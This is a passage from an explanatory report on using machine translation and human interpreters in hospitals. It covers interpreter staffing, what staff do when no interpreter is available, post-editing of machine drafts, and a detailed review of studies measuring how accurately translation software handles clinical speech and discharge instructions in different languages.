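Say 20 of the 30 are in Spanish and arrive at random over ten daytime hours. That is two an hour, each lasting a fifth of an hour, which gives a load of a = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Telephone engineers have a standard formula for the share of calls that find everyone busy, assuming that those callers go elsewhere instead of waiting:

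One interpreter: a / (1 + a) = 0.4 / 1.4 ≈ 29%

Two interpreters: (a²/2) / (1 + a + a²/2) = 0.08 / 1.48 ≈ 5%.

A single Spanish interpreter would be idle most of the day and still miss more than a quarter of the calls. A second interpreter would take most of the missed calls, but each would then spend only about a fifth of the shift on handovers. The hospital could fill the rest of their time with booked appointments, though that would make both interpreters harder to reach.

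The remaining ten handovers are harder to cover. If one of them is in Somali, the hospital needs 12 minutes of Somali interpreting a day and can't predict when. Covering every hour of the week would take more than four full-time interpreters, who would handle 84 minutes of handovers a week between them. Telephone interpreting companies avoid this problem by pooling demand. Fifty hospitals with one Somali handover a day each would generate ten hours of work a day, enough to justify keeping an interpreter on call.

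Demand also changes from month to month. Staff at the Health Plan of San Joaquin, a Californian insurer, told Haynes that a few members with high needs can cause a temporary spike in requests for a less common language, which the plan and its vendors can't easily staff for.

A large hospital can still provide much of its own interpreting. NHS England's *Improvement framework* describes how Nottingham University Hospitals began with a pool of Polish interpreters in 2015, trained volunteers and moved some of them into paid work. By March 2024 the service had 87 interpreters, offered 59 languages and managed 25,000 bookings a year. That is fewer than two interpreters per language on average, though some may speak several, and Nottingham keeps outside companies as a backup. The service saved almost £1 million between 2015 and 2021, compared with costs in 2014/15.

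### Why the fallback fails for rarer languages

A human fallback is most valuable in the languages the software handles worst. Feinberg and colleagues found that Google Translate made clinically significant errors in four of 28 passages (14.3%) in Spanish and Vietnamese and 24 of 56 (42.9%) in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. The exact rates are uncertain because the study used 14 passages per language, but the gap is large.

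Interpreters are often scarce in the same languages. According to Haynes, Contra Costa Health's small team has to support more than a dozen languages, including Khmu, which is spoken mainly in Laos, and Mayan languages. LanguageLine, the county's fallback, hasn't always been able to provide an interpreter when the team can't. Even when the county finds one, outdated equipment and poor connections may cut off the call.

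The two problems multiply. Assume, purely for illustration, that no interpreter answers in time for 2% of Spanish calls and 30% of calls in the less common languages. If errors and missed calls are independent, the share of passages with both a serious error and no interpreter to put it right is

Spanish and Vietnamese: 0.143 × 0.02 ≈ 0.3%

Less common languages: 0.429 × 0.30 ≈ 13%.

With three times as many errors and 15 times as many missed calls, those patients are 45 times as exposed. A hospital that reported only overall figures could miss this completely if most of its patients spoke Spanish.

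Better scheduling can't solve some interpreter shortages. A counsellor in *One-time interventions, it doesn’t lead to much*, a study of health services for young migrants in Sweden, said that only one or two interpreters were available for some languages. Speakers of Indigenous Latin American languages may need two interpreters, one between the Indigenous language and Spanish and another between Spanish and English, according to National Geographic's *For speakers of rare languages, COVID care was a struggle to navigate*. Both have to be free at the same time, every sentence takes longer, and the second interpreter can't correct the first one's mistakes.

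A supplier's list of languages won't show these gaps. Haynes notes that vendors typically count any language with some interpreter coverage, including rare ones with long waits. LanguageLine warns in its language list that less widely spoken languages "may require additional interpreter connect time". PSQH's *How To Ensure that Medical Teams Can Access Interpreters in Rare Languages* recommends making test calls in rare languages. A hospital should make some of these calls at three in the morning, and should also test whether the supplier can identify a language when the caller doesn't know its name.

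Where interpreters are available, technology can bring them in quickly. The Prince Charles Hospital in Queensland, Australia, began a trial of 24-hour video and telephone interpreting in its adult emergency department in November 2025. Metro North Health's *On-demand video interpreter service reducing barriers to healthcare* (2025) cites a similar trial in another state, where the average wait was 36 seconds across all languages and 20 seconds for common ones such as Arabic and Mandarin. Patients had previously waited up to several hours. If no video interpreter appears within 20 seconds, the app offers a telephone call, which widens the pool of available interpreters.

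Those are the other trial's results, and Queensland's may differ. If the results hold up, they weaken the case for using software in any serious conversation in a common language, since a qualified interpreter would be available in less than a minute. But a short average can include a very long wait. If 99 calls connect in 20 seconds and the hundredth takes 27 minutes, the average is still 36 seconds. The average may also leave out calls that nobody answers. Contra Costa's Khmu-speaking patients would learn more from the longest waits and the number of failed calls in each language than from the average.

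Slow connections also discourage staff from asking for an interpreter next time. One nurse quoted in *Nurses' Experiences of Working With Healthcare Interpreters When Caring for Patients*, a review of qualitative research, said they would have used interpreters far more often if a quick question hadn't meant calling and waiting 25 minutes. Nurses and doctors interviewed for *Long Overdue*, a study of interpreter telephones on hospital wards, also felt that delays affected whether they used the service again. This may help explain why *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* found that staff used professional interpreters in only 29% of visits that needed one, with no clear improvement across studies from 1997 to 2025.

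An app strengthens the temptation because it answers immediately. In a survey described in Boostlingo's *Three in Four Healthcare Leaders Would Turn to AI*, about three-quarters of the 123 respondents said they would turn to AI once the wait for an interpreter reached five minutes. Boostlingo sells both AI and human interpreting, and the sample wasn't representative. Still, staff probably won't follow a rule to wait 15 minutes for an interpreter on a busy night unless the hospital also tells them what they can do in the meantime.

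### When no interpreter can be reached

A woman in labour might arrive at three in the morning speaking Khmu. The telephone interpreting company has no Khmu interpreter available, and the hospital's translation app may not support the language. Staff can try a second company, a bilingual colleague, or another language she knows. Many Khmu speakers also speak Lao, for which an interpreter may be easier to find. If none of these options works, the hospital needs rules based on how long each decision can wait.

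| What the patient needs | What staff do without an interpreter |
|---|---|
| Treatment for an immediate danger to life | Go ahead under the hospital's normal emergency rules, and explain as much as possible with the app, gestures or pictures |
| Urgent facts, such as allergies, pregnancy or medicines taken | Ask through the app, mark the answers "unconfirmed", and check them without words where possible |
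| Directions, warmth, the toilet | Use the app or gestures |
| Discharge with new medicines | Keep the patient until an interpreter can explain them, if it is safe and the patient agrees |
| A non-urgent operation, a serious diagnosis, questions about abuse | Wait, and book an interpreter for a definite time |

Staff can often get information without relying on a translated answer, for example from a pregnancy test or the label on a pill bottle. If an app's translation of "no" is the only evidence that a patient isn't allergic to penicillin, the doctor may be able to choose a different antibiotic.

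Even an available interpreter can take too long to reach. A participant in *The current state of Spanish language resources for patients in Alabama*, a 2026 interview study, described staff fetching the video cart and connecting to an interpreter while a patient needs resuscitation, and said "that might be too late." The team shouldn't stop work to wait. One colleague can call the interpreter for the family while the others treat the patient, and might use the app in the meantime to tell the family, "We are helping him breathe."

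Contra Costa's emergency exception allows this kind of judgement. It covers treatment instructions, which are risky to translate by machine, so staff should give only what the patient needs before they can next try to reach an interpreter. "Take one tablet tonight, and we'll call you at nine" leaves much less to mistranslate than instructions for a ten-day course of tapering doses.

Making people wait for an interpreter can also harm them. A participant in *Respectful maternity care experiences of South Asian refugees in the US* arrived for a prenatal visit, but staff rescheduled it because no interpreter was available. Another delay could lead her to miss the visit. When a patient is already at the clinic, staff can at least measure her blood pressure and check the baby's heartbeat, then arrange the interpreter before giving her a new date.

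A relative may be the only person who can help at night. Zuckerberg San Francisco General's policy requires staff to make sure that a patient who asks for a relative to interpret isn't being coerced or facing violence from someone close to them. That is hard to establish without an interpreter, so it makes sense to wait to ask about safety at home until an interpreter is on the line and the relative has left the room.

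Whatever staff decide, the record should let the next person see what is uncertain:

- the patient's language and dialect, as far as anyone knows;
- which services staff called, when, and what happened;
- who or what translated, including the name of the app;
- which answers are unconfirmed, and which decisions relied on them;
- who will check them with an interpreter, and by what time.

Hospitals already keep part of this record for human interpreters. NorthBay, a California health system, requires staff who use its telephone interpreting service to record the interpreter's ID number and what was interpreted. The equivalent for an app would be its name and version, and the transcript if the hospital is allowed to keep one.

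Clinicians remain responsible for effective communication even if they record that the patient chose to go without an interpreter. McCourt (2020), in a teaching article for British emergency doctors, notes that a competent patient may choose an unqualified interpreter and that clinicians should document the choice, but that they keep this responsibility.

### Correcting drafts instead of joining conversations

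For written text, hospitals with few interpreters can use post-editing, in which a human translator corrects a machine draft before anyone relies on it. The translator doesn't have to be free when the doctor finishes writing, so the hospital can send the draft to someone in another city or hold it until the morning shift.

At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, staff now paste the English text for each discharge into software from Jaide Health, a translation start-up, and an interpreter corrects the draft. This cut the work on each discharge from about two hours to between five and ten minutes. Haynes reports that about 70% of the patients speak Spanish and that interpreters used to manage only about four discharges a day. Interpreters can spend the time they save on complex conversations, so using machine drafts for documents may also make it easier to hand live conversations over to them.

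The same approach can suit very short messages. General practices in Frimley, in the south of England, used AI to draft appointment reminders in six languages, including Nepali and Punjabi, and bilingual NHS staff checked them. The practices have reported fewer missed appointments since November 2023, according to NHS England. A reminder is worth checking closely because the practice will send the same wording to hundreds of people, whereas each discharge summary is different and someone has to check it in full.

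Briva-Iglesias reviews a study of discharge instructions in which Brewster and colleagues (2025) found that post-editing, where people correct machine drafts, could match or beat professional translation alone and took much less time. But reviewers in a study know their work is being examined, and an interpreter checking her fortieth discharge summary of the day may read less carefully.

Good drafts make it harder for reviewers to stay alert. In an internal evaluation based on feedback from the hospital's interpreters, Jaide rated more than 99% of Spanish discharge summaries "medically acceptable". At 99%, someone who reviews 40 a day would meet an unacceptable one about every two and a half days. She could read the rest quickly without missing anything serious, which would encourage her to keep reading quickly. The rating also depends on how alert the interpreters were, because any mistake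 they overlooked would have counted as acceptable.

The speed of the work raises a similar concern. If the papers for one discharge total 1,000 words, a reviewer who finishes in five minutes is reading 200 words a minute. That is a comfortable pace for reading the Spanish, but it leaves little time to compare it with the English. A reviewer who reads only the Spanish can catch clumsy grammar or an impossible dose, but would probably miss a plausible dose that differs from the doctor's or a warning the software left out.

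Briva-Iglesias warns that fluent output encourages people to rely on it too much, and that a poor interface can lead reviewers to check it without thinking. The review recommends flagging uncertainty about medicines, doses, negatives and times. Flags could help a tired interpreter see what to check, but she might also assume that the unmarked sentences are safe.

A hospital can test whether reviewers miss more errors as a shift goes on by planting errors in their work. A supervisor could change "twice a day" to "twice a week" in a few practice drafts, mix them into the ordinary workload, and count how many the reviewers correct, while a second person makes sure that no altered draft reaches a family. If reviewers catch 19 of 20 at the start of a shift and 14 of 20 at the end, the hospital has a reason to shorten the sessions, even if that loses some of the time the software saved.

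## What tests of spoken and written translation have found

Most studies of how accurate machine translation is in health care have tested it on documents. Researchers can give the same discharge sheet to a program and a translator and compare the results line by line. Speech is harder to test because someone has to record it, interpret it and find listeners who know both languages. According to Briva-Iglesias, most research on AI for spoken language has looked at tools that assist human interpreters, and much less has looked at software that does the interpreting.

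Some speech studies don't measure accuracy. For *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication*, Hudelson and Chappuis (2024) had staff at Geneva University Hospitals use a voice translation app in routine appointments, then asked staff and patients for feedback. According to Feinberg and colleagues, the professionals said they had achieved their goals in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the quality of communication in only 54%. A doctor who has heard a fluent mistranslation may well think the appointment went fine, so neither figure shows whether the translations were right.

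### Real clinic speech in six languages

The best recent evidence on accuracy comes from the August 2026 study by Feinberg and colleagues. They took 14 passages of physicians' speech from recorded clinic visits, averaging 78.5 words each, and compared the voice mode of Google Translate, as it stood in early 2026, with human interpreters. The test had four steps:

1. An investigator read each passage aloud to the app on an iPhone, once for each language. The interpreters heard the original recordings.
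2. Professional translators who hadn't seen the English originals put all the translations back into English.
3. Two researchers compared the returned English with what the physician had said.
4. A clinician with 25 years of experience decided which errors mattered clinically, without knowing the language or whether a person or the app had translated the passage.

The app made clinically significant errors in 28 of 84 translations (33.3%) and the interpreters in four of 84 (4.8%).

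| Language | App: passages with a clinically significant error, of 14 | Interpreter: the same |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

The app's error rate was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese and 42.9% in the other four languages. That difference is statistically significant, but the ranking of languages within each group means little because a single passage changes a language's rate by seven percentage points.

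The app and the interpreters translated the same passages, so the study can also show how often one failed where the other succeeded. The statistical test for such pairs uses the number that only the app got wrong (a) and the number that only the interpreter got wrong (h):

(a − h)² / (a + h)

The app failed 24 times where the interpreter succeeded, and the interpreter never failed where the app succeeded. These two counts, a and h, follow from the paper's reported value of 24.00. Since a − h must be 28 − 4 = 24, a + h must also be 24, so h is zero.

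The paper's abstract gives 45.07 for the same test, which can't be calculated from those counts. The paper also lists more clinical errors than linguistic ones for Burmese and Swahili, perhaps because the linguistic column counts only passages that were totally wrong. Neither problem changes the error counts.

Having an investigator read the passages aloud probably helped the app. The investigator kept the physicians' "ah" and "um", but the app didn't have to process 14 recordings that differed in pace, accent and background noise. On the other hand, someone using the app in a clinic might notice a garbled transcript and repeat the sentence, which the study didn't allow.

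Another weakness is the use of back-translation to judge errors, because human translators, like software, can add or hide errors when they translate text back into the original language. This could have distorted both error rates, but it doesn't easily explain a sevenfold gap, because the app's output and the interpreters' were back-translated in the same way.

The 4.8% also describes only a handful of interpreters in one area. A hospital with more experienced interpreters might see a wider gap.

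### A test of whether software is good enough

*Evaluating LingualAI*, published in May 2026, reported a more favourable result. UTHealth Houston both built and tested LingualAI, a clinical translation app. Native English and Spanish speakers acted out three scripted visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, totalling 33 lines. The app and certified medical interpreters translated every line, and nine bilingual clinicians rated the audio from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities.

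The study used a non-inferiority design, which tests whether the software is at most slightly worse than a human interpreter. An ordinary comparison tests whether the two differ, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. In a non-inferiority study, the researchers set in advance the largest shortfall they will tolerate, called the non-inferiority margin. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of shortfalls that fit the data reasonably well. The software passes only if the upper end of that range is below the margin.

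LingualAI's developers set the margin at 0.30 points.

| Quality | Interpreters' average lead | Upper end of the range | Software passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | No |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | No |
| Pacing | 0.40 | 0.55 | No |
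| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | No |
| Rhythm and intonation | 0.59 | 0.81 | No |
| Clinical confidence | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

For example, the software failed on vocabulary. The interpreters' average lead was 0.18, well inside the margin, but the data were also compatible with a lead of 0.32, which was outside it.

The developers gave three reasons for choosing a margin of 0.30. A common rule of thumb treats half a standard deviation as the smallest difference that matters, and ratings like these usually have a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 0.7, so half is 0.25 to 0.35. Earlier studies had used similar margins on five-point scales. Bilingual clinicians agreed that a shift of 0.30 would begin to affect their confidence without changing the literal meaning.

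These reasons are sensible, but they don't justify 0.30 in particular, and the choice of margin affected the result. When the developers tried a stricter margin of 0.20 on two of the three visits, only terminology passed. The claim that LingualAI conveys meaning about as well as an interpreter therefore depends on accepting the looser margin.

An average can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose the software matched the interpreter on most lines but scored 1 instead of 5 on 7.5% of them. Its average would fall by

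0.075 × 4 = 0.30 points.

In a script of 33 lines, that is two or three lines with the worst possible score. This probably didn't happen with LingualAI, because the developers' own review found that most of its errors were in delivery, such as misplaced pauses and a monotone voice. But a good average doesn't help a patient who needs to know which tablets to stop taking, and a study of critical errors would have to count those errors separately.

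The raters also disagreed a good deal. The study measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.31 overall, ranging from 0.24 for pacing to 0.41 for terminology. The developers held no training session for raters to compare scores, because they wanted first impressions. Some raters also dropped out, and only four rated the last visit. Alpha also tends to be low when nearly everyone gives the same high score, and the median was 5 for every quality.

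Low agreement between raters matters more than usual in a non-inferiority study. Raters who give nearly everything a 5 make it easier for the software to pass, because its scores then look like the interpreter's. Random disagreement makes passing harder by widening the confidence interval. The results for meaning and completeness are close enough to the margin that a better-trained panel might have changed them in either direction.

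The raters weren't told which voice was the software's, but many could probably guess from its mechanical delivery. That may have lowered its scores, particularly for fluency and clinical confidence. The scores are still relevant because patients will hear the same voice.

### Translating what the patient says

Feinberg and colleagues tested only physicians' speech. An older study found that patients' words can be harder for software. LingualAI's developers cite *Evaluation of Commercially Available Machine Interpretation Applications for Simple Clinical Communication* (Lee, Khoong and colleagues, 2023) as showing that none of three commercial apps was suitable for safe two-way clinical conversation.

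The apps were Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and one that the paper calls Apple iTranslate. The researchers wrote 105 short phrases for staff and 105 for patients to say before and after an operation, such as "Can you please point to where it hurts the most?" Native speakers recorded them without slang, and the researchers played the recordings to the apps in a quiet room. Bilingual assessors scored each translation out of 20 for accuracy, fluency, meaning and clinical risk, and a score of 16 or more counted as acceptable.

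| Direction | Acceptable translations, lowest to highest app | Interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 68% to 84% | 100% |
| English to Mandarin | 62% to 76% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 37% to 41% | 100% |
| Mandarin to English | 36% to 39% | 100% |

The non-inferiority margin was 15 percentage points, so the test had to show that at least 85% of an app's translations were acceptable. Google Translate came close from English to Spanish, with 84%, but the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 77%. None of the apps came near the 85% threshold when translating patients' speech into English.

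Some errors would have been obvious, as when "Did I need any blood transfusions during surgery?" came out as "During the operation, I was not mathematically." Others would have been easy to miss. "Do you have any medicine in your bag?" became a question about medicine in your back, and one app shortened "I need to pee right now. Where is the bathroom?" to its second sentence, losing the urgency. The Spanish for "why" (*por qué*) and "because" (*porque*) sound nearly the same, so a patient who asked why a machine kept beeping seemed to be explaining something.

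Lee and colleagues made their recordings in February 2021, so the percentages describe software that no longer exists. Lee and colleagues suggest that speech recognition was better for English than for the other languages, which would explain why the apps did so much worse with patients. Recognition has improved a great deal since then. LingualAI met its margin for terminology and meaning in both directions between English and Spanish. But the people playing patients were reading a script, and LingualAI's weaknesses in vocabulary and cultural appropriateness appeared mainly in their lines.

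For most other languages, the question is still open. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a systematic review that found more errors in longer discussions, in non-European languages and in translation into English. All three conditions apply when a patient gives a long account of symptoms in Burmese to an English-speaking clinician. Feinberg and colleagues didn't test translation into English.

### Transcripts of real appointments

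In a study from Taiwan, *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 real heart and lung appointments conducted in Chinese. They transcribed both sides of the conversations, 2,450 utterances in all, including false starts and unfinished sentences. They translated the transcripts into Japanese with GPT-4o, Google Translate and UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app. Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of the translations of 40 utterances from 0 to 5. GPT-4o had a median rating of 5, and the other two each had a median of 2.

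This result is limited evidence about live speech, because GPT-4o and Google Translate received typed text. Only UD Talk had to recognise speech, and its input was a research assistant carefully reading the transcripts aloud. Nobody tested a human interpreter, so the scores don't show how close GPT-4o came to one. An investigator also picked the 40 utterances by hand, after leaving out any that all three systems translated identically, so a hospital can't use the medians to estimate how many errors to expect in an appointment.

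The researchers also told GPT-4o who was speaking and what kind of clinic it was, but gave Google Translate no such instructions. This seems a fair test of what each product can do, since a language model can use such information. However, someone who pastes a single sentence into ChatGPT may not get the same quality.

The study provides an unplanned test of speech recognition. UD Talk's translation relies mainly on Google's technology, so the two systems should give the same Japanese whenever UD Talk recognizes the Chinese correctly. They matched in 96.7% of utterances from the lung clinic but only 74.5% from the heart clinic. Chao and colleagues describe the heart patients' accounts as more fragmented, which may explain the difference. If so, fragmented speech can cause recognition errors even when it is read aloud clearly.

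One example shows why the interpreters preferred GPT-4o. A patient's relative stumbled over the Chinese term for a kidney function reading. The term includes a character that also means "finger", and Google Translate's Japanese output meant that the patient's finger and "the index finger of his kidney" were in bad condition. GPT-4o correctly conveyed that his kidney function was poor.

But GPT-4o's version of the same sentence has a problem that the published commentary doesn't mention. The relative said that the patient really couldn't have any more injections. In GPT-4o's Japanese, the relative says that they had *been told* he couldn't. A doctor who heard this might assume that a colleague had already ruled the injections out. The interpreters praised GPT-4o for making implied meanings clear and repairing broken sentences, but a model that does this can also add something nobody said,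 in a translation that sounds better than a literal one.

### Written instructions, language by language

Studies of discharge instructions are larger and cover more languages, so they help show how much performance varies. Machine translation into Spanish does well in nearly all of them. *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish* (Ray, Kats and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with professional translators on 20 sets of instructions for children's families. Their scores differed by 1.6 points on a 100-point quality scale, within the five-point margin set in advance for equivalence. The professional translators who judged the results preferred GPT-4o's version 52% of the time.

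The accuracy of machine translation also depends on the language. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, tested Microsoft's Azure AI Translator on 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. They divided the instructions into 148 sections and had professional translators grade each one without knowing whether software or a person had translated it. In Spanish, 7% of sections had an error that could affect care, whether translated by the software or by professionals. In Vietnamese, the rate was 41% for the software and 14% for professionals. The rates were 52% and 20% in Chinese, and 92% and 13% in Somali.

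One translation in the study turned the "changes in sensation" to expect after surgery into "changes in poetry". A more dangerous error appeared in an instruction to check that a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, was in the right place before each feeding. The translation called it a test tube. The published examples aren't labelled as machine or professional translations.

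The Seattle team had tried to adapt the engine by training it on the hospital's own translated leaflets. Certified bilingual staff found that this improved only the Vietnamese translations, even though the team had more leaflets in Spanish (1,917) than in Vietnamese (433). The vendor didn't offer the option for Somali, the language that most needed it.

A language's share of the internet does not reliably predict how well software translates it. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o in six languages. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the overall quality of its Armenian translations at 2.4 out of 5, against 3.6 for professional translations. Its Somali translations also did badly. But its Bengali translations scored 3.6, against 3.5 for professional ones, even though researchers usually class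 Bengali as short of digital text. Chinese and Arabic have far more text online, yet GPT-4o's translations in those languages generally scored below the professional versions.

An earlier study, *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (2024), found potentially significant errors in 33.3% of ChatGPT's Haitian Creole translations and 23.3% of Google's, compared with 8.3% of professional translations. Both tools were comparable to professionals in Spanish and Portuguese. By contrast, *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, found ChatGPT-4 generally more accurate than Google Translate, especially in Chinese and Russian. A hospital therefore can't assume that the best tool for one language will be the best for another.

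Brewster and colleagues' post-editing results also varied by language. Linguists took 7.1 minutes on average to correct one of GPT-4o's drafts, compared with 16.8 to translate from scratch. Armenian linguists spent 11.2 minutes on each draft, nearly as long as a fresh translation, and raised the quality from 2.4 to 3.9. Somali linguists also started from poor drafts but spent only 3.9 minutes on each, and their corrected versions scored lower than professional translations for accuracy and fluency. The study had too few translators to prove that the Somali editors hurried, but a hospital should be suspicious if its editors spend the least time on the language that the software translates worst.

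### Margins and human standards

Two studies of Chinese translation seem to contradict each other. Martos and colleagues found machine translation inferior to professional translation on all four scales. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a conference abstract, tested 53 real instructions and found both Google Translate and GPT-4o non-inferior on the same scales.

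The difference in margins can't fully explain the two studies' different results. The allowed shortfall was 0.2 points out of 5 in the Seattle study and 0.5 in the conference study, but the Seattle software would have failed even with a margin of 0.5. Its smallest shortfall in Chinese was 0.49 points, for adequacy, and the upper end of the range was 0.64. On the other three scales, the upper end was above 1.

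Differences between the systems are a more likely cause. The Seattle hospital had chosen a conventional translation engine over a large language model because its informatics leaders worried that a language model might make things up. But the conference study used Google Translate, which isn't a chatbot either, so the type of software can't be the whole explanation.

A finding of "non-inferior to professionals" also depends on how good the professionals are. In the Seattle study, 20% of the professionally translated Chinese sections had errors that could affect care. If the professionals in another study were even weaker, the same software would look better against them. The remaining possibility is that the graders had different standards. Graders in the conference study often mistook machine translations for professional ones.

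### Scripts and ordinary speech

The two most recent speech studies also reached different results, even for Spanish. LingualAI came within its margin for meaning, while Google Translate made clinically significant errors in two of 14 Spanish passages and the interpreter made none. The studies tested different products on different kinds of speech. LingualAI's actors read complete sentences such as "Are you still doing the Budesonide irrigations?" The physicians recorded by Feinberg and colleagues switched from one thought to another mid-sentence. One of them explained autoimmune disease as "when like the body attacks itself", and a translation of that passage turned it into advice about "self-prevention".

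Scripts are useful because they give every system the same words and make omissions easy to spot. But a result from a script is weak evidence of how a system will handle a patient who interrupts, mumbles or changes the subject. Tests on polished leaflets are similarly weak evidence for the notes that doctors type at the end of a shift, which are harder to translate. The Seattle study used instructions the hospital had actually issued, but 79% of them were templates.

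### Sentences, sections and whole documents

The same translations can look reassuring or alarming, depending on what researchers count. Martos and colleagues counted errors both by section and by document.

| Language | Sections with an error that could affect care: software / professional | Whole documents with at least one: software / professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% / 7% | 24% / 12% |
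| Vietnamese | 41% / 14% | 82% / 38% |
| Chinese | 52% / 20% | 88% / 59% |
| Somali | 92% / 13% | 97% / 32% |

Most of the increase comes from the number of sections in each document, which averaged a little over four. If 7% of sections had errors and these fell at random, about 26% of documents would contain at least one, close to the 24% that the researchers found for the software's Spanish.

In the Spanish row, the software and the professionals each made errors in ten sections, but the software's errors were spread over eight documents and the professionals' over four. That difference could easily be chance in a sample of 34. If it's real, though, the software's errors would affect twice as many families as the same number of errors by professionals.

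In a University of California, San Francisco study by Kong and colleagues, published online in 2025 and in print in 2026, ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. Kokorelias and colleagues report that accuracy in Russian was about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google, and they attribute this to long, complicated English sentences rather than a shortage of Russian text.

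At 90% accuracy, a sheet with 20 sentences would have two wrong ones on average. Most of those errors were evidently harmless, because Kong and colleagues found potential for harm in at most 6% of instruction sets. That is far below the Seattle figures, probably partly because the Seattle study's count of errors that could affect care included any that might only delay it.

The passages in the speech study by Feinberg and colleagues were about as long as a short discharge sheet. Suppose each passage had five sentences of roughly 15 words, and that the app was equally likely to make a serious error in any of them. A 33.3% error rate per passage would then mean an error rate per sentence of

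1 − (1 − 0.333)^(1/5) ≈ 8%.

An app that translates 92% of sentences correctly could still make an error in a third of five-sentence passages. Accuracy by passage is usually the more useful measure for a patient, because one wrong sentence about a medicine can mislead them even if the other four are correct.

### Who decides what counts as an error

Automatic scoring is the cheapest way to assess a translation, but the least reliable for the errors that matter most. University of Colorado researchers compared several automatic scores with clinicians' reviews of Spanish discharge instructions (Lammert, 2026, *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*). The scores often missed errors in doses, urgency and negatives. If software changes "take with food" to "do not take with food", most of the words still match the reference translation,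 so the score stays acceptable.

Human judges can have good reasons to disagree about a translation. In the study by Chao and colleagues, some of the lay raters didn't mind imperfect grammar if they could follow the meaning, while the interpreters were strict about wrong medical terms. In the study by Feinberg and colleagues, the clinician accepted "swelling" as a translation of "cyst" because a cyst can look like a swelling. Another doctor might have objected that a patient who has been told about swelling won't know to mention a cyst at the next appointment. Because only one clinician decided which errors were significant, we can't know how many of the 32 a colleague would have counted.

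None of these judges was a patient trying to follow the instructions. Lee and colleagues suggested testing whether people can correctly carry out a translated instruction. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a similar proposal from Anyaegbuna and colleagues at Stanford, who want evidence that patients understand software's translations as well as they understand a professional's. Such a test would fail a translation that is accurate but too difficult, and pass a clumsy one that everybody understands. It would need care, because a patient can do the right thing by guessing.

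### What nobody has tested yet

The products that hospitals can buy now are mostly newer than the ones in these studies. Feinberg and colleagues used Google Translate in early 2026, and Google put Gemini 3.5 Live Translate into the app that June. The 33.3% figure predates the new model, which may make fewer errors or different ones. The studies also don't cover OpenAI's live translation model, Apple's Live Translation, Microsoft's Interpreter for Teams, Word360's Wondaa or LanguageLine's automated interpreter. For documents, the most recent language model in the studies with human judges is GPT-4o, from 2024.

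The evidence is most limited for systems that translate speech directly into speech. LingualAI and the older apps all work from a transcript, so their results are little help in judging a model that starts talking before the speaker has finished.

Every accuracy study here also used language from health care. A court that wants to know how often software mistranslates a tenant's account of an eviction, or a benefits office considering it for interviews, would have to rely on figures from discharge sheets and clinic visits. Legal terms differ from medical ones, and the person speaking may be arguing with the official rather than asking for help.

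The speech tests also scored separate lines or passages rather than whole conversations between people who depended on the software. In a real appointment, a doctor might notice that an answer made no sense and ask again, which would make the software safer than its error rate suggests. Or the doctor might base the next questions on a mistranslated answer. Researchers could find out which happens more often by recording live appointments and having bilingual reviewers follow each error to the end of the visit.

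## Deciding whether to deploy, and monitoring use afterwards

Published accuracy figures mostly describe products, languages and conversations other than the ones a hospital has in mind, so the hospital has to run its own tests before it switches a system on. It should decide before testing which results would make it refuse to deploy the system, because someone may have announced a launch date by the time the results arrive, which would make refusing harder.

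### Testing the permitted uses

The tests should cover the conversations on the hospital's list, in every language on the app's menu and in both directions. For a registration desk, they should include names, dates of birth, directions and appointment times, spoken by old and young people in the dialects the hospital's patients use. Some testers should deliberately bring up topics that are not on the list. The clerk is supposed to stop using the app if someone mentions a tight chest while confirming an address, but she can do that only if she recognises the symptom in the translation.

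Testers should try the software at the desk where it will be used, on the hospital's own network. In *The feasibility of using artificial intelligence-powered translation software*, Chow, Maurya and colleagues describe a trial at Fairfield Hospital in Sydney that ran into problems a test with clean recordings would have missed. The guest Wi-Fi delayed the translations until the team switched to a 5G SIM card, and even then the connection sometimes dropped. Patients weren't sure when to start speaking and talked over the app. Some spoke softly or mixed English with Arabic, and relatives interrupted.

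The trial, published in July 2026, involved ten Arabic-speaking women with low-risk pregnancies. Each had one antenatal appointment with an interpreter and a later one through the app, with an interpreter in the room to watch for serious errors. Five of the women were satisfied with the app, and six reported no difficulty understanding it. But the interpreters rated only one of the ten translations clear. They found factual errors in six of the ten appointments and, in four, misleading information that might cause harm.

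These ratings may be too harsh, because one interpreter made 90% of them, knew that software had produced the translations, and belonged to a profession that such software threatens. Ten appointments is also a tiny sample. If four in ten had potentially harmful errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Even 12% would be far too high for a routine clinic, so a trial this small can be enough to reject a system, but approving one would require a much larger trial.

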